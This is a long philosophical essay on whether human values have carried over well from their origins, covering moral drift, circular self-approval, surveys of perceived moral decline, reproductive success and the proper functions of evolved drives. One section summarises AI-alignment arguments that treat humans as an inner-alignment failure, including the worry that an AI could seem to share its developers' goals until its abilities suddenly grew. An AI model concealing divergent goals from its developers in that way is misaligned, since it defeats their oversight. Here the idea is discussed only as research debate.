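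The calculation shows that both theories predict growing resemblance to ourselves, so observing that trend can't help us choose between them. It doesn't show that values actually change at random. Schwitzgebel proposes looking for evidence where the theories' predictions differ. He argues that if some values are objectively correct, cultures should be drawn to them. Cultures that start near +0.8 should stay close to it, and a culture that starts at −0.6 should move up over the centuries. If change is random, no position should be hard to leave, and trends should run in both directions. He suggests surveying many cultures over several centuries or even millennia, which he admits would be difficult to do well.

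Societies can return to slavery after giving it up. It had died out in England by about 1200, but four and a half centuries later English colonists were running slave plantations in the Caribbean. The abolition of the last two centuries may last longer, though two centuries is not very long on the scale the survey would need.

A long trend in one direction would not settle the matter either. An anonymous commenter on the post described a random walk with momentum, in which a value that has started moving one way tends to keep going. The early direction is random, but the path looks purposeful. Schwitzgebel replied that comparing cultures might therefore be more useful than studying the history of one, because chance momentum should carry different cultures in different directions. That would work best if the cultures were independent, but trade, conquest and television have made modern societies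 much less so. A trend they share may have started by chance in one society and spread to the others.

Even if real magnets exist, their pull might have nothing to do with morality. Schwitzgebel credits François Kammerer with suggesting that capitalism might pull values in a consistent direction. Another commenter proposed that larger cooperating groups tend to defeat smaller ones, so wider solidarity spreads because the groups that have it win. The survey could detect a pull without relying on our present values, which is a considerable advantage. But we would still need some reason to think that the values it leads to are good, and our own approval would be a poor reason because our values would already be close to them.

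### When circularity is harmless

An obvious defence of judging by present values is that nobody can do better. Every evaluation starts from some values, and a person who set all of hers aside would have nothing to judge with. The Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath compared people who revise their beliefs to sailors who must rebuild their ship on the open sea. They can replace any plank, but only while standing on others, and they can never start afresh in dry dock. Neurath was writing about scientific knowledge, but the comparison applies equally well to values.

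He seems right that we can't judge our values without relying on some of them, but that doesn't make every way of doing so equally good. Relying on a value can reveal a fault in it, just as the sailors can find a rotten plank by standing on it, but this can't show whether our values as a whole have drifted.

A more careful defence is that a circular test does no harm if it could have returned a bad verdict. An auditor who checks a company's accounts against the company's own rulebook may still find fraud. An auditor who checks the rulebook against the rulebook will never find anything. What matters is how much more likely a good result is if all is well than if it isn't, and Bayes' rule makes this exact:

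odds after the test = odds before × P(pass | carried over well) / P(pass | carried over badly)

Suppose we test whether our values carried over well by asking whether we approve of them. We would almost certainly pass whether they had carried over well or badly, because either way we would approve of the values we ended up with. If both probabilities of passing are 0.99, the likelihood ratio is 1, so passing doesn't change the odds that our values carried over well. The five-step argument is viciously circular in this way.

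We could instead test whether our practices and particular judgements fit our more general principles. Someone might think it wrong to cause severe pain for a trivial benefit, and also think there is nothing wrong with cheap pork. When she learns how the pigs live, she has to give up one of these beliefs or find a relevant difference between this case and others. Suppose societies pass this test 90% of the time when their values have carried over well and 60% of the time when they haven't. If we were 50% confident that a society's values had carried over well, learning that it passed would raise our confidence to 60%. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But the test can provide some evidence without relying on values other than our own.

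Judging by present values can also produce a damning verdict, which answers the objection that the verdict will always be favorable. In 1852 Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, told an audience in Rochester, New York, that the principles of the Declaration of Independence were sound and that the nation was false to them. He was judging his country by its own professed values. People today condemn factory farming and long solitary confinement in much the same way.

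A test that can fail is informative only if it fails more often when values have carried over badly than when they have carried over well. Comparing our particular judgements with our general principles also misses any drift that affects both together. A society that gradually stopped caring about animals might lose both its objection to cruel farming and the principle behind that objection, and its values would still be consistent. Longer reflection might reveal more conflicts, but it also starts from the values people happen to have.

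One could avoid the problem by defining "correct" as "approved by us now". The five-step argument would then be sound, but its conclusion that human values carried over well would mean only that we approve of the values we ended up with. The society with the blood feud could say the same about itself just as truthfully.

### Most people think morality is getting worse

Most people think morality has declined, whereas one might expect them to think their own age the best so far if self-approval came as easily as the sceptic suggests. In *The illusion of moral decline*, Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023) collected 177 survey questions that had asked a total of 220,772 Americans, between 1949 and 2019, whether other people's morality had changed. A majority reported decline on 84% of the questions, and the proportion of people who did so hardly varied over the 70 years. A majority also reported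 decline on 86% of another 58 questions, which were put to 354,120 people in 59 other countries.

The psychologists also asked people to rate how "kind, honest, nice, and good" others were at different times, on a scale from 1 to 7. In a sample of 698 Americans, the average was 4.91 for the year 2000, 4.76 for 2010 and 4.39 for 2020. In a later study, 387 people also rated years before they were born. Their average was 5.14 for 20 years before their birth and 5.13 for the year of their birth. Whatever their age, they placed the start of the supposed decline at about the time they were born, and their average rating for 2021 was 4.27.

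Mastroianni and Gilbert argue that this decline is an illusion. They found 107 survey questions that asked Americans about the morality of the day without any comparison to the past. Each had been asked at least twice, at least ten years apart, and together they drew answers from 4.5 million people. The answers barely changed between 1965 and 2020, and the year of the survey explained less than 0.3% of the variation on average. Mastroianni and Gilbert favour the explanation that people hear mostly bad news about strangers in the present and forget bad things about the past more readily than good ones. Their experiments fit this account but don't show that it is the cause.

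Ratings could also stay flat while behaviour improved, if people now expect more of each other. Mastroianni and Gilbert compare this to traffic in Los Angeles, which people might have called heavy in both 1942 and 2022, though there was far more of it in 2022. They answer that most of their questions concerned specific acts, such as letting a stranger go ahead in a queue, whose meaning has probably not shifted much. That is a good answer for everyday courtesy, but it wouldn't help with a question about whether people treat animals well, because what counts as treating them well has also changed.

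These findings are less of a problem for the sceptic than they first appear. Respondents who complain that people have become less kind are still judging both periods by their own idea of kindness. They think their neighbours fall short of a standard they themselves still accept. But when the surveys asked about particular groups, 59% of respondents said that the treatment of African Americans had improved, and 50% said the same about gay people. Moral norms themselves have shifted in these areas, and there people do tend to prefer the present. So a person can believe that values have improved and behaviour has got worse, because she approves of her own values and may think that most of her contemporaries don't live up to them.

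A more recent experiment separated values from behaviour and then tried to change people's view of the past. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) recruited 240 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned 121 to chat with a language model trained only on English text published before 1930, and the other 119 to chat with a current model, GPT-5.5. Participants then tried to predict their model's moral judgements. One item described a married woman who takes a paid job although her husband can support the household. Participants guessed whether the model would call this good, bad or neither, and what reason it would give.

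Before and after the session, participants rated how much people valued being kind, honest, nice and good, both today and about 100 years ago. In a separate question, they rated how well people lived up to those values.

| Ratings of how much people valued being kind and honest | 1930 model, before and after | Current model, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| People 100 years ago, from 1 to 7 | 5.49, then 4.66 | 5.54, then 5.39 |
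| People today minus people 100 years ago | −0.80, then 0.07 | −0.61, then −0.54 |
| Participants who said people value it less today | 61%, then 41% | 54%, then 50% |

After talking to the 1930 model, participants on average no longer perceived a decline in values. Their ratings of people today did not change significantly, so the shift came from a lower opinion of the past. The gap between past and present narrowed by 0.79 points more in this group than in the other (95% CI 0.44 to 1.15). Ratings of how well people lived up to their values moved in the same direction, but slightly less.

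The experiment can't show what people in 1930 believed. The historical model was trained on writing by people who managed to publish, and Yakura and colleagues warn against treating it as a person from the period. The two models also differ in size and style, participants knew when they were talking to the historical model, and the researchers measured the effect only minutes later.

Many participants questioned the 1930 model about women's rights, race and homosexuality, where its answers were likely to shock them. Afterwards, participants gave people of that time lower marks for valuing kindness and honesty in general, and Yakura and colleagues think the choice of questions may have driven part of the change. But someone in 1930 who believed that a married woman should leave a scarce job to a man with a family might have thought this both kind and fair. Participants seem to have marked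 people down for not sharing a modern view of what kindness covers. They were not clearly more likely than the other group to say that the conversation had made them reconsider their own values, though one wondered what people believe now "that future generations will find shocking".

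## Judging by reproductive success

One way out of the circle is to choose a standard that our approval can't affect, and reproductive success is the obvious candidate. By this standard, a modern value has carried over well if acting on it still spreads one's genes. The source value is the selection pressure. A society that kept the blood feud and one that abolished it would both be judged by how many descendants they had, and either might do badly.

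Biologists usually care more about a gene's share of the population than about raw numbers. Suppose that couples in a small family line average two surviving children while everyone else averages three. The line's share falls by about a third in each generation, and after five generations it is (2/3)⁵, or about 13%, of what it was at the start. If everyone else also averaged two, the line's share would stay the same. In South Korea, where the average is below one, a couple with two children is increasing its share. Whether a couple counts as successful therefore depends on how many children other people have, which is odd if we want to know whether the couple's own values carried over.

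### Why AI researchers took up the standard

Much of the recent interest in this standard comes from people who worry about artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave an influential version of the argument in *AGI Ruin*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in 2022. He treats humans as a case of inner alignment failure, and stresses that they don't pursue inclusive fitness even though it is a very simple measure. On his account, the break came long after people took up farming, when they acquired a great deal of new technology, including contraception, far too quickly for selection to keep up. He fears that an AI could likewise seem to share its developers' goals until its abilities suddenly grew.

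In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague, separates two claims. The modest one is that people regularly trade fitness off against other things they value. The more controversial one is that the future would not be particularly good if an AI's objectives included goodness only in the way our values include fitness.

People clearly don't make spreading their genes their main goal. In *A lot of people want kids*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares note that people compete for promotions far more than for chances to donate to sperm or egg banks, and that the banks have to pay their donors. Most tyrants never tried to use their power to have thousands of children. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a person's cells with different molecular machinery, prevents every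 illness, lengthens healthy life and leaves the personality unchanged. They expect that many parents would be thrilled for their children to have it, which suggests that parents love their children and don't care much about the genes.

None of this implies that people ought to have more descendants, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim it does. Their argument requires only a gap between the measure that shaped a mind and what that mind ends up wanting. When an AI shows such a gap, its developers have failed, because they intended something else. Natural selection has no intentions, so we would need some other reason to call the human gap a failure.

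The judgment also depends on whether we are asking about people's aims or the effects of their actions. A contributor to *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* observes that genes can spread widely without the organisms that carry them wanting this. Nobody in the ancestral environment had the concept of genetic fitness, so people couldn't differ in how much they cared about it, and selection can only act on differences. Since our indifference to our genes is not new, the standard has to rest on the effects of our actions, which have changed.

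### Fitness as a measure of selection

One reply to Yudkowsky denies that fitness was ever what evolution selected for. Imagine a breeder who likes pale moths and owns 100 of them, whose colour depends on a single gene with a pale version and a dark version. Of these moths, 36 have two pale copies, 48 have one of each, and 16 have two dark copies, which makes 120 pale copies and 80 dark ones. The breeder lets all of the first group breed, three quarters of the second and half of the third. If every moth that breeds passes on 100 copies, the next generation receives 5,400 pale copies and 2,600 dark ones. We can then work out the fitness of each version:

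pale: 5,400 / 120 = 45

dark: 2,600 / 80 = 32.5

The breeder was selecting for paleness, and the two numbers measure how strongly. It would be strange to say that the breeder was selecting for fitness. The arithmetic is the same when birds do the selecting. In English industrial towns, soot made dark moths harder for birds to see, and dark moths became common. When the air cleared, pale moths became common again. Selection favoured opposite traits in the two periods, but the favoured trait by definition had the higher fitness each time.

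*Concepts of fitness and selection* examines four major definitions of fitness, including inclusive fitness, and argues that fitness measures the intensity of selection under each of them. It adds that this is why one can state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness.

If the reply is right, selection favoured particular traits, such as tenderness towards infants and sexual jealousy, and most people still have them. A different standard would then be whether each drive still does what it evolved to do.

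The reply seems right about how selection works, but reproductive success can still be used as a standard, because we can count descendants whether or not anything aimed at producing them. The reply does remove the main reason for choosing this count over others, which is the idea that humans were assigned a goal and abandoned it.

### What Ev would have predicted

In a thought experiment from the same debate, an observer called Ev knows how humans lived in the ancestral environment and tries to predict what they will do in the modern one. If Ev notices that most of what people do helps them leave descendants, and concludes that they will always do whatever has that effect, Ev will be badly wrong in expecting rich people to have enormous families and men to be eager to donate sperm.

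Now suppose Ev has paid more attention to what people enjoy and what wears them out. Contraception would be much less surprising, because people who want sex but dread a fifth infant have an obvious use for it. Ev would also be right to expect friendship, gossip, jealousy and grief. But even then, Ev might not foresee that some people would devote their lives to pure mathematics, or that doctors would cross the world to rid strangers of smallpox.

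The first Ev makes the same mistake as the biologists Tooby and Cosmides criticised. The second Ev predicts better, but that doesn't mean we should judge values by whether Ev could have predicted them. The end of smallpox would have astonished Ev, yet few people think it shows that human values went wrong. A massacre of a neighbouring people might have surprised Ev much less.

### Counting copies or counting shares

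Anyone who judges by reproduction also has to decide what to count. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell counts copies of human genes. He estimates that humans have done more than 10,000 times as well as a typical great ape species, and concludes that they are a huge success by evolutionary standards. A critic replied that selection promotes genes that increase their share of the gene pool, and that people knowingly pass up chances to increase their own genes' share.

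The critic described a gene that helps its carriers slightly but harms the whole species as it becomes more common. To put invented numbers on this, let *p* be the proportion of the population that carries the gene, and suppose that each individual leaves the following number of descendants:

carriers: 1.1 × (1 − 0.2*p*)

non-carriers: 1 − 0.2*p*

Carriers always do 10% better than non-carriers, so the gene spreads until everyone has it. At that point *p* is 1 and each individual leaves 0.88 descendants, so the population shrinks by 12% each generation. Judged by its share of the population, the gene has done as well as possible, even though the number of copies is falling toward zero.

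Counting each person's share of the gene pool is closer to how selection works, but it can't show whether human values as a whole carried over well. The shares always add up to the same total, so humanity can't gain or lose overall. Humanity has done very well if we count copies of genes instead. But the human population has grown largely because food supplies increased and fewer children died, so its size reveals little about whether people's present desires spread their genes. Farm animals have also done well. When a commenter on Cannell's post suggested total body mass as a rough measure of success, the only species ahead of humans was cattle, because people breed them for food.

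Katja Grace proposes an even broader measure in *Have we really forsaken natural selection?*. She argues that selection, in the widest sense, favours whatever tends to exist, whether genes, ideas, tools or rocks. She thinks humans may be doing astonishingly well by this measure, because they have a decent chance of lasting a very long time and spreading to other galaxies. Critics objected that natural selection favours relative fitness even when this drives a whole group to extinction, so humans can't have evolved to make their species last.

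Another commenter on Grace's post doubted that the dispute has a right answer, and gave an example much like the treatment that replaces DNA. People who replace their DNA have failed completely if evolution selected for genes made of DNA, but they may have succeeded if it selected for hereditary material of any kind. Both descriptions fit the history of animal evolution, because all the genes in it were made of DNA. The pupil had the same difficulty with 2, 4, 8. Before we could use the standard to extend old values to new cases, we would have to decide how to extend the standard itself.

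### The man with hundreds of children

Suppose we set these doubts aside and use the ordinary measure, a person's inclusive fitness compared with other people's. A man who donates sperm as often as clinics allow may father hundreds of children without meeting any of them. If he has 300 and the average man has two, he has done 150 times as well as average. He may also have wronged nobody, unlike the fertility doctors who deceived their patients. If so, any discomfort with rating him this highly must come from something other than wrongdoing.

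The results are even stranger under Hamilton's rule, by which a man who persuades his brother to father 300 extra children gains as much as he would from 150 of his own. An afternoon spent persuading his brother could therefore count for far more than raising a family himself. Judging by reproductive success also implies that values carried over badly in a couple who spend twenty years bringing up two children when they could have brought up five, or in a couple who adopt an orphan instead of having another child.

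In practice, few men could live like the donor. By one informal estimate, sperm banks accept 1% to 10% of applicants, and customers then pass over many of those accepted. Donors have to visit the clinic regularly and abstain from orgasm between visits, which can make it harder to find a partner. Demand for sperm is also limited, so if every man volunteered, most would father no children this way. But most men have never asked whether a clinic would take them, and they don't regret not asking the way they might regret never having had a child.

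A defender could accept all this and still consistently call the donor the best modern example of faithfulness to the ancestral source, but ordinary modern parents have much more in common with ancestral parents than he does. Ancestral parents knew nothing of genes, and many of them carried, fed and mourned their children. The donor could resemble them only in the number of his descendants, and he has far more than they did.

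One philosopher, Thompson (2022), has tried to keep reproduction central without this result. *Evolution, Morality and the Fabric of Society* defends a social contract theory whose first principle is to maximise people's opportunities for reproductive success. He derives principles of inclusion, liberty and equality from it. Individuals have no duty to take those opportunities, so the theory doesn't condemn the couple with two children, or people who want none. But under this theory, even someone who declines every opportunity to reproduce does nothing wrong, so we can't use it to judge whether that person's values carried over well. It is a standard for how a society treats its members.

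### Hanson's dilemma

The economist Robin Hanson reaches the standard differently in *Which Of Your Origins Are You?*. He starts by noting that our values are detailed enough for the situations we usually meet but very vague about anything else. To work out what we want in a strange future, we can look for patterns in our past choices and intuitions, much as a scientist fits a curve to scattered points. Any pattern we find will require us to treat some of those choices and intuitions as errors. Hanson thinks knowing what caused our values might help us find deeper and simpler patterns, but we would then have to decide which causes to embrace and which to reject as accidents.

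Hanson describes two extremes. A person could embrace every random influence on her choices, including how someone happened to word a question. Or she could see herself mainly as the product of natural selection, both genetic and cultural, and take her core value to be success in that competition. She would then treat her other values as guesses about how to succeed, and give up any that stopped working. Between these extremes, she would embrace some values that selection once favoured, even if they no longer help her succeed, and reject other influences as errors. Hanson can't find a satisfactory principle for deciding which influences to embrace and which to reject. He finds the first extreme hard to accept, so he is tempted by the second, though he admits that it might feel awkward.

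One of Hanson's readers tested the second extreme with two possible futures. In one, your descendants become small, mindless rodents that an alien species likes and carries around the galaxy. In the other, your descendants are intelligent but far fewer, and the aliens confine them to Earth. Both lines last for millions of years. The rodents clearly have more reproductive success, yet the reader expects Hanson to prefer the intelligent descendants, as nearly everyone would. If so, he cares what his descendants are like as well as how many there are, and might also want them to be honest or kind.

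Hanson turned down the first extreme because it was hard to accept. A galaxy of mindless rodents is at least as hard to accept, so intuition should count against that extreme too, and he shouldn't discard a preference for intelligent descendants as one more accident. His comparison with curve fitting also weakens his case. A simple curve is attractive when it passes near most of the points, but "win the selection game" doesn't fit the couple with two children, the adoptive parents or nearly every man who has never donated sperm.

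A more basic objection is that people aren't obliged to serve whatever caused their values. Suppose a couple have a daughter because they need someone to take over the farm. That explains why she exists, but it doesn't oblige her to farm, and she isn't mistaken about who she is if she becomes a nurse. The same seems true of natural selection. In Nautilus' *Just Because It's Natural Doesn't Mean It's Good*, a biologist who admires evolution rejects Alexander Pope's claim that whatever is, is right, and expects most other biologists to reject it too. Another of Hanson's readers makes the related point that someone can admit her values are an accident of biology and upbringing and still apply them to the far future without contradicting herself. This reader thinks she is making a choice rather than discovering an answer, unless there are objective moral facts.

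Hanson asks what other principled options there are, and the objection doesn't include one. He is right that a person who keeps some inherited values and discards others should be able to say why. But the lack of a precise line doesn't force anyone to keep them all or discard them all. Similarly, we have no exact rule for when a child becomes an adult, but we don't conclude that everybody is an adult or that nobody is.

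### The verdict on the three changes

By this standard, contraception is the clearest failure, because most couples in rich countries would have more descendants if they raised as many children as they could. Where food is short, having fewer children may leave a couple with more grandchildren, since they can give each child more. Commenters on Cannell's post noted that low fertility may correct itself, because groups with more children gradually replace groups with fewer. If the difference is partly genetic, people who strongly want children will become more common, and human values will start to look better by this standard without anyone changing their mind.

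The standard gives less guidance on wider moral circles. A gift to a stranger abroad almost never helps the giver's relatives, so by Hamilton's rule it is a loss unless it improves the giver's reputation. But most gifts are small and don't affect how many children the giver has. Buying pork from a factory farm doesn't affect that either. Reproductive success can rank values only where they affect reproduction, so it gives almost no reason to prefer a person who cares about pigs to one who doesn't.

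Judged by reproductive success, loyalty to a nation has mixed results. Taxes that pay for hospitals and schools may well help the taxpayer's own children, but a soldier who dies childless for his compatriots has probably lowered his inclusive fitness, unless his death saved close relatives. By this standard, a deserter who goes home and raises six children has better values than that soldier. Nesse (1994), commenting on the theory that selection can favour whole groups, wrote that he knew of no trait that lowers an individual's inclusive fitness and raises the fitness of the group. If he was right, the readiness to take risks for one's group probably evolved because it helped the people who took them, or their kin. In a band of 30 people, the comrades a man saved might include his brother and two cousins, but in a modern army they are mostly strangers.

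## Judging by what each evolved drive was for

Counting descendants combines everything a person does into one total. But selection favoured hunger, fear of heights and tenderness towards infants for different reasons. We could therefore judge each drive separately, and say that it has carried over well if it still does what selection favoured it for doing. A woman with no children may do badly if we count descendants, but her appetite can still keep her fed and her fear of heights can still keep her off ledges.

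### Proper functions

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) argues for defining function by this kind of history. Roughly, a thing has a proper function if it is a copy of earlier things that had some effect, and it exists partly because they had that effect. A diseased heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping. A standard for values also has to allow for drives that fail to do what they are for.

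The definition also covers customs, learned behaviour, tools and conscious intentions. A contraceptive pill's proper function is to prevent conception, and the function of a couple's plan to stop at two children is to stop them at two. If the pill works, both fulfil their functions, but the couple's sexual desire may not fulfil its own. To judge how well ancestral values carried over, we have to look at the inherited drive rather than the plan or the pill.

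A trait's function can also change. The ancestors of penguins used their forelimbs to fly, but penguins use theirs to swim, so a flipper isn't a failed wing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) describes one solution, which is to define a trait's function by what it was recently selected for. It is unclear how recent the selection has to be for human drives. People have farmed for hundreds of generations, which may have changed what some drives contribute to survival and reproduction. If contraception stays common for long enough, sexual desire might acquire a function that contraception doesn't interfere with.

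### Proper and actual domains

A drive responds to cues, which can mislead. In *The cognitive foundations of cultural stability and diversity*, Sperber and Hirschfeld (2004) define a mental mechanism's proper domain as the things it has the function of dealing with, and its actual domain as everything that triggers it. For example, many birds recognise wasps and avoid eating them. Hover flies would make a good meal, but they have evolved black and yellow stripes like those of wasps, so the birds avoid them too. Hover flies are therefore in the actual domain of the birds' wasp detector, but not in its proper domain, which includes only wasps.

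People trigger one another's evolved mechanisms on purpose. Portraits and masks engage our ability to recognise faces, though neither is a face. A woman wearing make-up has a real face, so she is within that ability's proper domain, even if the make-up leads others to underestimate her age.

Sperber and Hirschfeld assume that the mind consists largely of specialised mechanisms, which they acknowledge is controversial. But the distinction requires only that a drive responds to cues and that the cues are sometimes wrong.

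### Pets and giant eggs

People's tenderness towards pets is a good example. In 1943 the Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz suggested that large eyes, a high forehead and round cheeks prompt adults to care for an infant. In a foraging camp, most creatures with these features were human babies, many of them related to the adults around them. Adults who felt tenderness fed and guarded the babies, more of the babies survived, and the disposition spread. Its proper function is therefore probably to keep the babies in one's care alive.

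A puppy has many of the same features as a baby, and its owner feels the same tenderness, buys it food and takes it to the vet. Her parental drive is working normally, but her care for the puppy doesn't make any child more likely to survive. The puppy is in the actual domain of parental care but outside its proper domain. Breeders have widened the gap between the two domains by producing dogs with flatter faces and larger eyes, much as selection gave hover flies their stripes.

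By this standard, the owner's tenderness has misfired, though keeping a dog may serve other drives, such as those for company and safety. Few owners would mind. Adoption is harder to judge. If parental care is for raising one's own genetic offspring, an adopted daughter is a false positive, like a cuckoo chick in a warbler's nest. If it is for raising whichever children are in one's care, she is the kind of child it is for. Most children whom ancestral parents raised were their relatives, so both descriptions fit the past about equally well.

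Some artificial objects trigger a drive more strongly than the real thing does. Biologists call them supernormal stimuli, and the biologist Niko Tinbergen made them famous. He and his colleagues offered oystercatchers a choice between a normal-sized egg, a larger gull's egg and an enormous model egg. The birds usually chose the enormous one, although they could hardly sit on it. Herring gull chicks, which peck at the red spot on a parent's bill to get food, pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a lifelike model of a gull's head.

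A preference for larger eggs would have done an oystercatcher little harm in the wild, where its nest never held an oversized egg, so there was little selection for an upper limit. Our taste for sugar is probably similar. It led our ancestors to ripe fruit, and it now leads people to sweets far more sugary than any fruit their ancestors could have found. Judging the taste by what it was for gives a sensible result here. It used to improve people's diets and now often makes them worse, and most people who struggle with it would agree that something has gone wrong.

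### Seven drives and their scores

In *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight responded to people who cite falling birth rates as a warning about AI. Dynomight suspected that evolution had done better with intermediate goals than with reproduction itself, and tried to score many of these goals. They came from a 2010 model by the psychologist Douglas Kenrick and his colleagues, which relates human motives to reproduction. The scores run from 0, meaning that modern people completely disregard the goal, to 10, meaning that they pursue it as strongly as their ancestors did.

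| Goal | Score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Status | 10 | People seem to want it as much as ever |
| Physical needs | 9.5 | People avoid hunger and cold, but many eat badly |
| Self-protection | 9 | People avoid danger, but handle uncertain risks poorly |
| Finding a mate | 8 | Interest is still very high, despite substitutes and other activities |
| Keeping a mate | 8 | Divorce has fallen since the 1980s, but ancestral rates are unclear |
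| Parenting | 7 | Many go to great lengths to have children, but birth rates are falling |
| Friends and family | 6 | Most adults could make more friends, and television is a substitute |

The average is 8.2. Dynomight calls the numbers made up and expects other people's to differ, but thinks the overall conclusion is fairly robust.

Dynomight also warns against choosing evolution's goals to match modern behaviour. It would be silly to conclude that evolution succeeded in making us watch short videos because people spend hours watching them on their phones. Avoiding starvation is a fairer test, because it mattered to reproduction throughout the ancestral past and we could have named it as a goal without looking at modern behaviour.

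Kenrick's list only partly avoids this mistake. Psychologists work mainly with living people, so a drive that most people had lost would be unlikely to appear on their list. The scores also measure how strongly people pursue each goal, but the standard is whether the drive still has its old effect. A man who eats sweets all day pursues food as keenly as any forager. The average of 8.2 therefore suggests that people have kept their old drives, which few would dispute, but not that those drives still have their old effects.

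One of Dynomight's readers pointed out that people resist some substitutes. Most would happily eat a sweet with no calories but would be horrified by a pill that produced the joys of parenthood without a child. The reader compared us favourably with birds that neglect their own eggs for huge fake ones. If this is right, some drives include a partial defence against false positives. For example, most dog owners would rescue their child before their dog.

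### The desire for status

The top score for status reflects an argument in Eli Tyre's *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*. What earns status varies from military success to scientific citations, yet people in every culture learn to recognise it. Many then spend decades on careers that didn't exist among foragers. Tyre thought that the desire for status had carried over remarkably well, and that this was mildly encouraging about AI.

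Several readers replied that status was never the target, and that many people now pursue it in ways that leave them with fewer descendants. They argued that one can always find some pattern in what a creature ends up wanting, but the difficulty with AI is choosing the pattern in advance. Tyre accepted that evolution had failed when judged by reproduction, but still found it notable that people could pursue something as abstract as status in such different surroundings.

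This reply is weaker against the present standard. Hearts were never a target either, but they have functions. If status-seeking spread because it won people allies, food and mates, it has a function, and we can ask whether it still serves that function.

Readers also gave examples of the drive misfiring, such as arguing with strangers on internet forums, mastering an obscure hobby and playing the hero in a computer game. A defender answered that these all bring "human status", which is what the drive was for. But the defender then raised a better objection, that we may have formed our idea of human status by watching what people seek. If so, had people evolved to seek something slightly different, we would have called that status instead. The defender pointed out that grooming is a sign of status in some primates, and that learning this had not made the defender want to be groomed.

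Tyre had wondered about the same problem in a footnote and later called the original a "badly written post". The revised claim was only that evolution can make people pursue an abstract idea as well as things they can see or taste. Even this is uncertain. Another reader suggested that a boy may want to sit with the popular children at lunch and dream of being a film star at dinner without a single idea connecting the two. He may just like to believe that other people like him.

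Whether the forum and the computer game count as misfires depends on how we describe what the drive was for. If it was for winning other people's admiration, the forum may provide plenty of it, but the game provides none. If it was for getting the food and allies that admiration used to bring, both usually fail to provide them.

### The frog and the fly

Philosophers usually use a frog to illustrate this problem. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, and in its pond nearly all of these are flies or other edible insects. If someone flicks a small pellet past, the frog snaps at that too. This is a mistake if the mechanism is for catching flies, but not if it is for catching small, dark, moving things.

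Jerry Fodor argued in 1990 that natural selection can't settle which of these descriptions is correct. Frogs that caught flies had more offspring, and so did frogs that caught small, dark, moving things, because they were the same frogs eating the same meals. Any explanation of their success is therefore equally true with either description.

Millikan interprets the signal from the frog's eyes by how the frog uses it. The signal sets off the tongue, and the tongue helped ancestral frogs only when it brought back food, so the signal means that food is present and is mistaken when a pellet triggers it. Karen Neander objected that, by this reasoning, the signal would have to mean "uninfected food with no crow about", since an infected fly wouldn't have helped either, nor would a healthy one with a crow standing nearby. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Millikan replies that the frog's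 eyes couldn't detect such things and so can't have had the function of reporting them.

Collier explains in *Seeing Past Causes* that, on Neander's 2017 theory, a simple perceptual state is about whatever it has the function of being caused by. This favours the view that the frog's perceptual state is about a small, dark, moving thing, since the frog's eyes respond to size, shade and movement. Philosophers have proposed many other answers, but according to *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, the consensus seems to be that none of them is convincing.

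A story by Paul Pietroski raises a similar problem for desires. The kimu are imaginary creatures that can't see colour until a mutation makes some of them respond to red and enjoy the experience. Those with the mutation climb a hill each morning to see the sunrise, which happens to keep them away from predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only because of this. Pietroski thinks these kimu plainly want to see something red, but on Millikan's theory what they want has to do with avoiding predators, even though they may never have noticed any.

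Now suppose the predators die out. The kimu still climb the hill and enjoy the sunrise, but their desire no longer does what it was selected to do. By the present standard, it has stopped carrying over well, although the kimu have lost nothing they care about. Seeing red helped them survive only by getting them up the hill, which counts against the reply that the desire's function was to see red things.

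### What compassion was for

Compassion raises the same difficulty, and the answer matters more. In a 2010 review, the psychologist Jennifer Goetz and her colleagues proposed that compassion's main function was to help protect the weak and those who suffer. This is plausible, but narrower and broader descriptions fit much of the same history. In a foraging camp, the helpless and distressed were often children, and those who comforted them were often their parents. Compassion might have evolved to help one's own children, the helpless in general, or anything that shows distress.

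If compassion evolved to protect one's own children, a donation to a famine appeal is a misfire, like the bird's response to a hover fly. If it evolved to protect the helpless, the donation is faithful to that purpose, and concern for a pig in a narrow crate probably is too. The broadest description of what compassion was for includes the pig, but it also includes an actor who weeps convincingly in a film. It leaves out a fish that suffocates without any expression we can read, although the fish may be suffering and the actor isn't.

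If our ancestors often met crying children from hostile bands, and those who helped them did worse as a result, selection should have favoured a narrower response. Psychologists could look for signs of one today, which could help identify what the drive was for. But this kind of evidence can't settle cases our ancestors never met, such as a televised famine or a factory farm. To apply the drive's function to those cases, we have to choose how to describe it, and people will tend to choose the description that fits their existing views.

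### Natural law and contraception

People judged sex by its purpose long before anyone knew about natural selection. In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas argued that sex is for producing and raising children, and that having sex in a way that prevents conception is wrong. He considered the objection that nobody sins by walking on his hands, though hands aren't for walking. He answered that walking on one's hands barely harms human good, whereas preventing conception works against the survival of the species.

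The best-known modern statement is *Humanae Vitae*, which Pope Paul VI issued in 1968. It teaches that sex has two meanings, uniting the couple and giving life, and that God has joined these meanings, so people may not separate them on their own initiative. This applies to every act of sex within a marriage, so even a couple with six children may not use the pill. But a couple with good reasons to space their births may limit sex to days when the woman is naturally infertile.

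Critics replied that a couple who plan around infertile days are avoiding conception just as deliberately. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, a Catholic convert, defended the distinction in her essay *Contraception and Chastity*. She accepted that couples using either method may have the same further aim, but she thought contraception made intercourse a different kind of act because the couple have made it infertile. A couple who wait for an infertile day have ordinary intercourse, which happens to be infertile through nothing they have done to it. She added that anyone who accepts contraception will find it hard to object to other sexual acts that can't lead to children. Many readers agreed and concluded that there was nothing wrong with those acts.

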